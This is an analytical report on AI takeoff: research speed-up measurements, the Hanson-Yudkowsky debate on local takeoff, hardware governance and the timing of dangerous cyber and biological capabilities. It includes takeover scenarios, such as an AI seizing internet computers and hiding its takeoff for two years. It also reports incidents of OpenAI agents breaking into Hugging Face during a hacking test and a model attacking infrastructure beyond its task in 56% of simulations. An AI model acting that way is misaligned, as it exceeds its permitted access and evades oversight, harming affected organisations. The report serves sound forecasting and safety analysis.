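Data could also limit the software loop. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead practise on problems that software can mark. AI research also offers quick feedback, but an AI learning biology may have to wait for slow, expensive laboratory experiments.

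### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), and compared wages and compute prices with the amounts of labour and compute each company used. If compute becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using more than 10 per cent more of it per employee, the elasticity is above 1.

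They tested two versions of the production formula. The first uses research compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that 100 times as much labour would make research about 35 times as fast, with no upper limit on the speed-up as labour grows. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding labour doesn't speed up research unless the number of experiments also increases.

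The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Judged by the price of computing power, they seem to have chosen to replace people with chips. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share on experiments even as these became more expensive, they probably could not replace experiments with labour.

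Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, a software explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The plausibility of a software explosion therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models.

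The data cannot settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had fewer than 30 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, so the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. If the true ratio changed a lot over time, both estimates could be wrong. The high estimate also depends on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which implies a maximum speed-up of about 325-fold rather than no maximum.

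Davidson offers some evidence against the need for large experiments. Training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer full-scale experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This evidence is weaker if much of the progress came from algorithms that help mainly at large scale, because the growth of training runs could then have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments.

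### Whether present feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The paper measures AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

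They estimate from past growth rates that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. In their calculation, each doubling of efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must at least double research effort again, so each point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers little or no help at that time. Anthropic engineers have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the required 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

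They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months.

The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year, but Epoch AI's broadest estimate is tenfold. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the higher rate would lower the requirement from 15 per cent a point to about 7 per cent, and the present 9 per cent would be enough. The calculation therefore gives only a weak reason to doubt that progress can already sustain itself.

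Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to almost nothing would double overall efficiency, and progress would then stall. AI might also become much better at programming and mathematics, where it can check results easily, while improving more slowly at most other work.

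Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower economic loop, in which money from better AI pays for more chips and data. This loop is already operating, and it could speed up progress even if software improvements alone could not. But because it depends on buying hardware, factory output eventually limits its speed.

### Tasks that still need people

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can speed up research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A software explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

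If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli shows that even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives the maximum as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

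| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

In the column for zero elasticity, if AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, people can put ten times as much work into each of the remaining tasks. At higher elasticities, a large surplus of AI work partly makes up for the shortage of human work. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation.

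Research capacity also cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. For example, if a company's chips can run AIs that supply 99 times as much labour as its human staff, capacity can rise at most 100-fold, even if AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks. To exceed that limit, the company needs more chips or more efficient AI.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI capability is growing from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people, and attributes a little under half of the growth to better software rather than more compute.

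He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest includes only improvements that do not depend on scale. The combined estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, while research labour at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold.

In his model, capability and efficiency each have a rate of return that must exceed 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws.

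Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. This suggests that the number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips may limit progress before the tasks that still need humans do.

The model has two large omissions. It leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress even if both returns are above 1. It also leaves out full automation, because it assumes that some tasks always need people. With full automation, the maximum in the table would no longer apply, so progress could be faster.

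### Speed-ups measured so far

The newest evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR found that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

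Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. If the share is right, AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

Most other measurements concern individual workers, and their results vary widely. The earlier figures in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues.

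| What researchers measured | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of experienced open-source programmers, early 2025 | Lower with AI | METR |
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity, early 2026 | 1.4–2 times | METR |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Anthropic |
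| Anthropic staff's own estimates with its best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls reported by METR |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The largest speedup figures are the least informative about overall progress, because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments and training runs. METR itself considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers.

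The 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had also doubled, and the newer model scored less than about five points higher, the increase in effort would exceed Cunningham's threshold of 15 per cent per point. But workers' estimates of their own productivity are a poor measure of a whole company's research effort.

METR's finding is compatible with Cunningham's conclusion that progress cannot yet sustain itself, because AI can double the speed of research once without producing a further doubling, and because Anthropic's compute kept growing during the period. But the finding is some evidence against the lowest estimates of elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, research can never become more than twice as fast without extra compute. If progress speeds up by much more than that while compute grows no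 faster than before, such a low elasticity will be hard to defend.

The measurement has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI's general usefulness has improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's previous estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, was about 1.7.

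METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

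## Who would control a takeoff and where it would happen

METR's measurements concern one company, which is keeping the causes of its speed-up secret. If research there sped up much further, the company might leave everyone else behind, or its rivals and suppliers might grow along with it. A takeoff is local if one project becomes more capable than the rest of the world put together. It is global if many companies and countries advance together and none gets far ahead.

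### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson argued against a local takeoff before his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argues that futurists underestimate how much each part of a modern economy depends on the others. For example, smaller chips keep getting harder to design, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. A local takeoff would need a technology that advances through its own discoveries alone and is powerful enough by itself to let a small group take over the world. Hanson wrote that no such technology had yet appeared.

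*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts in which the two argued about who would control a takeoff. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve those tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without having become radically productive. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

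Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, even with his own chip factory and power station, because using computers to make better computers was too weak a feedback loop. He also accepts part of Hanson's point about supply chains. A company that buys its chips and electricity cannot improve them itself, so its gains compound only in the work it does in-house. He guesses that even the Soviet Union could not have conquered the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the country had no factories to make more.

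Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently advanced technology could take over the work of its own supply chain. A nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds things atom by atom, could make more nanofactories. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 per cent still has to wait for somebody to build a factory. If every country could rebuild its weapons within minutes, the same improvement could start a military crisis. Yudkowsky therefore expects races to become less stable as each competitor does more of the work itself. If software minds think 10,000 times as fast as people, a one-day lead gives them the equivalent of about 27 years of human thinking time.

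Today, AI research on existing chips comes closest to a process that could produce a takeoff within one company, because a company can do all of that research in-house. The dispute over whether a takeoff would be local therefore depends largely on how much software can improve without new hardware.

Who would control a takeoff also depends on whether AI projects can use each other's discoveries, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about this too. Hanson lists leaks of information and shared standards among the factors that keep competitors close together, and thinks they explain why the gains from industry spread more widely than those from earlier revolutions. Yudkowsky replies that developers in 2008 shared almost nothing their AI programs had learned, because the designs were so different that it was easier to start again from raw data. For the same reason, he expected each AI's improvements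 to stay within its own project.

This has not happened with language models. Most use similar transformer designs, developers routinely build on models that others have published, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers. But Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-like skill in one job that could not also learn many others. Hanson suspected that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a human in conversation.

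The two also disagreed about speed. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. Hanson calculated that to go from unimportant to dominant in a week, an AI would have to double its capability about 60 times, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that reaching a critical point might first take some years, and that even a two-year takeoff would support his argument.

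Hanson pointed out that if others noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping the secret for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

### From the size of the stack to its owners

If AGI needs only a small stack, almost any capable group could be the first to build it. In Steven Byrnes's scenario, ten H100 chips would be enough, so a university department or a start-up could do it. However, the group that discovers the method might not control the takeoff. To run millions of copies, it would need a large share of the world's chips, and it would have to rent them, sell the method to someone who owns them, or steal access.

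Yudkowsky says in the debate that two developers can normally use the same good design, but an AI that seized all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. So if AGI needs only a small technology stack, it is hard to predict where a takeoff would start, but power may not stay widely spread.

If AGI needs one of the largest data centres, only a few companies could build it. If it needs many more chips than exist, its developers would depend on everyone who helps make those chips. Forethought uses this reasoning to describe who would gain power from each of its three feedback loops, assuming that each loop adds to the earlier ones.

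| What drives the takeoff | Who controls it | Countries most likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Possibly a single company |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Less concentrated |
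| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus owners of mines, construction firms and energy | The same countries, China, the Gulf states and many others | Broadly distributed |

Forethought expects a software takeoff to start in the United States because most AI computing power and most leading developers are there. The company with the most chips and the best algorithms would move fastest and might pull very far ahead. An industrial takeoff would favour countries that can build quickly, which requires a strong industrial base and permissive regulation. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries may generally have an advantage here.

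The first row treats the owners of chips and the owners of algorithms as one group, but in 2026 they are often different companies. Google and SpaceXAI own both, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. During a software takeoff, Anthropic would have the algorithms, but Amazon could switch off the machines at New Carlisle. A contract governs that relationship now, and it is unclear how well it would hold if one side were about to become far more powerful than the other.

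Governments may also have some control over a takeoff, because a state can send officials to a data centre on its territory or order a utility to disconnect it. "The United States" in the table could therefore mean an American company acting alone or the federal government in control of it, which are very different outcomes.

### Single suppliers

Forethought's last column suggests that a larger stack spreads power more widely. This seems right for money. Hanson's list of factors includes firms' dependence on each other's products, because suppliers then share in a winner's gains. Nvidia, for example, gets much of its revenue from companies competing to lead in AI.

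Many companies contribute to an AI chip, but a few of them have control over its production because each can stop it. ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. Further along the supply chain are TSMC and the three makers of fast memory, two of them Korean.

The power to stop production is also much narrower than a share in control. ASML can refuse to sell a machine, and the Dutch government can block the sale, but neither can decide what a laboratory trains on chips TSMC has already made. Ownership is concentrated again at the other end of the chain, where a few large cloud companies buy more than half of what Nvidia sells to data centres.

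Those buyers could also do without their suppliers for a while. If the total stock of AI computing power grows about 2.5 times a year, as Epoch AI finds that chip sales do, a company that can buy no more chips will have this much of the compute it would otherwise have had:

| Time without new chips | Remaining share of expected compute |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |

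In a slow industrial takeoff, losing 84 per cent of expected compute would probably end a company's lead. But if the company's software were improving a thousandfold, as in Forethought's bumpy scenario, a suppliers' boycott that reduced its expected compute by a factor of 2.5 over a year would have little effect. The suppliers would regain their influence only when software improvements ran out, and by then the company might have AI good enough to design substitutes for their products.

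A large technology stack spreads power only if takeoff keeps using up new hardware. If building AGI requires a huge stack with a long supply chain, but AGI can then improve itself with little new hardware, power concentrates after AGI is built.

### How others catch up

A leader's advantage also depends on how soon others can repeat its results. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple formula:

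performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips and algorithms improve each year, so a developer can train a better model for the same money or the same model for less. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

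As training improves, a model of a given quality costs less to train, so more people can train one. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. At the same time, the same spending produces a better model, which they call the performance effect. By the time a small company can afford to train a model as good as last year's best, the largest developer has used the same improvements to train a better one.

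The delay before a follower repeats a result can be estimated from its budget. If the leader spends R times as much on training, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, a follower with a constant budget needs

log R / log g years

The table uses two values of g. Genewein and colleagues estimate the first, a fourfold annual fall in cost. The second, 24-fold, multiplies MIRI's median estimate for catching up, 16-fold a year, by a 1.5-fold improvement in computing per dollar.

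| Leader's spending compared with the follower's | Delay if costs fall 4-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 24-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 40 months | 17 months |
| 1,000 times | 60 months | 26 months |

The formula assumes that everyone has the same algorithms. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret, and that some also design their own chips. The transformer results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can also widen the leader's advantage by helping more at larger scale. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others have.

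Getting access to an existing model is much quicker than training one from scratch. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and nobody can recall it. Spies can also steal the parameters. Small companies can pay to use a leading developer's model over the internet, but the developer can set conditions or cut them off.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models, those with published parameters, were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated the average gap at about three months, using a broader index of ability. The two estimates used different methods, so they are weak evidence that the gap has narrowed.

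By the formula, a three-month delay corresponds to a spending disadvantage of only 1.4 to 2.2 times. The delay is so short partly because most of the best open models come from large companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which can also learn from the leaders' published methods and models. The three-month figure may also understate the gap, because developers can train for the benchmarks and the comparison leaves out the leaders' best unreleased models. It is weak evidence of what a small group could train for itself. Such a group can still download the open models, though the largest ones need a server with several expensive chips to run at a useful speed.

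The faster progress is, the more control over a takeoff a lead of a few months could give. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company three months ahead has about 1.8 times as much as its follower. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the follower still reaches each stage three months later, the leader has more than 300 times as much. The follower would catch up once the leader approached a limit, unless the leader had used its three-month lead to stop the follower.

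For many products the leader's advantage disappears sooner. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. Further improvement is almost worthless, so everyone ends up equal. But where competitors gain only at each other's expense, as in financial trading, a small lead can bring most of the reward. A struggle between rival AI projects would probably be more like trading than reading digits, so a takeoff could still be local even if useful AI spreads widely.

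### Governing AI through hardware

Governments that want to influence a takeoff often focus on hardware, because chips and data centres are easier to count than ideas. How well this works depends on which technology stack AGI needs.

Rules on large data centres would do little if ten H100s were enough for AGI. People and organisations around the world own millions of such chips, and a project that used ten of them would look like ordinary business. Governments would have to track almost every advanced chip or restrict research itself. They could still make it harder for a successful project to expand, for instance by requiring cloud companies to investigate any new customer who suddenly wanted 100,000 chips.

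Hardware rules look much more promising if AGI needs a frontier cluster, because only a few companies have one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require tests and risk assessments for the largest training runs, and that cloud companies check their customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and prepare to shut down harmful models quickly. Amazon has already used this kind of power, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But no cloud company can cut off a developer that owns its data centres, so governments would have to supervise those developers directly.

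Efficiency gains slowly undermine rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10^26. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. Lawmakers can lower a threshold to keep up, but it then covers more and more developers. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect oversight of the largest developers to address the worst risks only temporarily, giving others time to prepare. A pause has the same problem, because the longer leading companies wait, the more others can afford to train the model they are holding back.

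A training threshold also doesn't cover much of what happens after training, because someone who steals or downloads a finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

If takeoff needs new chips, governments can act through the supply chain. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. A few governments could impose these limits because so few companies make the products, in some cases only one. If ten lithography companies in ten countries competed, power would be spread more evenly, but the supply chain would be much harder to control.

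Such controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules. V3 came close to the best American models of 2024. In 2023, Huawei sold a phone with a processor that China's SMIC had made with older lithography machines. Export controls also give the target country a strong reason to build its own suppliers, and China would be one of the countries best placed to do so in Forethought's industrial takeoff.

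Supply-chain controls affect only future chip deliveries, so they would be nearly useless in a sudden software takeoff. A government would have to act at the data centres within weeks or months, and it would first have to know that the takeoff had begun. Power meters and satellite images would not reveal this, because the same chips would be drawing the same electricity as before. Officials would need inspectors inside the AI company or reports from its staff.

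## When dangerous capabilities arrive relative to AGI

An AI doesn't have to match people at everything to cause large-scale harm, so inspectors who watched only for the start of a takeoff could miss earlier dangers. An AI that did match people at all cognitive work might still need them to run its power stations and chip factories. Forecasters therefore have three dates to estimate: when an AI can cause large-scale harm, when it can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and when AI could maintain its own technology stack without people.

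### What each date depends on

In the strict model, a capability arrives when the last of its own requirements is ready. AGI has many requirements, so one missing requirement can delay it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. If those abilities took another 20 years, AGI would too. But an AI may not need them to break into a computer network, because a break-in can take hours rather than months.

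| Capability | What the AI must be able to do | What it needs in the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattack | Find and exploit software flaws, and plan over many steps | Rented computing power and poorly defended targets |
| Help with biological weapons | Give correct advice on laboratory work | A person with a laboratory and materials |
| AGI | Nearly all cognitive work | Enough chips to train and run it |
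| Self-sufficient AI | All the work of maintaining and expanding the stack | Robots, mines, factories and power stations under AI control |

A delay to AGI also delays dangerous capabilities only if both are held up by the same missing input. A chip shortage that slows all AI progress delays cyberattack capabilities as well as AGI. But if only AGI needs better memory, dangerous capabilities can keep arriving without it, and people spend longer with AI that is dangerous but not yet AGI.

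Dangerous capabilities and AGI could still arrive close together. If Steven Byrnes is right that a new method will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, that method might bring dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and AGI almost at once, whereas language models have developed more unevenly.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

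AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. However, neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

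AISI's newest test network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, 2026). A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the results are weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. A real attacker would also have to outpace any security team watching.

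GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. An attacker needs very little of the technology stack to use such a model, although training it takes an enormous data centre. The model's developer can cut off an attacker, but that protection weakens as open models catch up. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

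- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI was rating its own model, but outside tests also found a large improvement. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

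A "Critical" model may still be unable to break into some systems. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems when Irregular tested it, but no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

The most capable model is not always the first to cause harm, because the danger also depends on whether a model uses its abilities without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built simulations that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, which is better at hacking,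 did not try in any.

These capabilities arrived while AI still fell short of people in other work, and while people still directed the research at Anthropic.

### Biology

Progress in biology has been less dramatic. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity but only High, the level below, in biology and chemistry. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but reports mixed changes from earlier models, not a distinct step up. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, also found that an early test version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when OpenAI had switched off a separate layer of safeguards. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

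The best evidence on practical help comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how to build a virus. One group could use leading mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
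|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored stages. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

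Results on computer-based tests look very different. In a study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several biology benchmarks. One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If that were the whole explanation, better models might not help novices much.

But SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later studied the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* (2026), this suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they could help novices. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

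Novices may also be the wrong people to study, since trained scientists already have laboratory skills and may need help with only a few difficult steps. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced groups, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had changed that threshold by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so the date when a model crosses it depends partly on Anthropic's definition.

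In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). That is a weak standard, which much legitimate research would meet, but the case shows that trained scientists are a concern as well as novices.

Some biological capabilities may not need a frontier model. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised AI models to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. The article describes such models as relatively lightweight. The data and laboratories they need are a different stack from AGI's, and a shortage of data centres would do little to delay these capabilities.

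### AI that could maintain its own stack

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, with all their supporting infrastructure, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair power stations, mine raw materials, make chips and build new data centres. Cotra uses this milestone partly because people disagree about what counts as AGI but can fairly easily picture what AIs would have to do to survive alone.

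An AI could have all the abilities it needs for self-sufficiency and still depend on people. If companies still employed people to maintain power stations, for example, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots to replace them before the electricity failed. Cotra expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate their work within a couple of years of AI becoming capable of it. She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and probably will within ten.

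The journalist Timothy B. Lee's forecast is very different from Cotra's. In their *Asterisk* magazine debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, which better AI could fix quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, because human hands are extremely sensitive and a human body can work for decades without factory repairs. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. He expected them to spread everywhere, but they have not.

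Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with human-like abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable ones. A simple calculation gives similar numbers. If factories make P robots in the first year and production grows by a factor of g each year, the total after n years is

P × (g^n − 1) / (g − 1)

The table assumes that factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and that none wear out.

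| Growth in production | Time to make 100 million robots | Time to make 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 13 years | 17 years |
| 3 times a year | 9 years | 11 years |
| 10 times a year | 5 years | 6 years |

If self-sufficiency takes 100 million robots, production would have to nearly triple every year, starting now, to meet Cotra's ten-year forecast. Lee doubts that this growth will start now, because he does not think today's robots are good enough to count toward the total. The forecast is easier to meet if AI needs fewer robots, or if AIs much cleverer than people can speed up production.

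Robots' durability has little effect on how long it takes to reach a working population of 100 million, unless they wear out very quickly. With production doubling each year, about half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old, so a one-year lifespan delays reaching 100 million by only about a year. But if each robot lasts only a week, reaching 100 million takes about 20 years instead of 13.

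Robots would also need know-how. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this know-how while the experts are still there. A sufficiently general AI could also work out much of it by trial and error.

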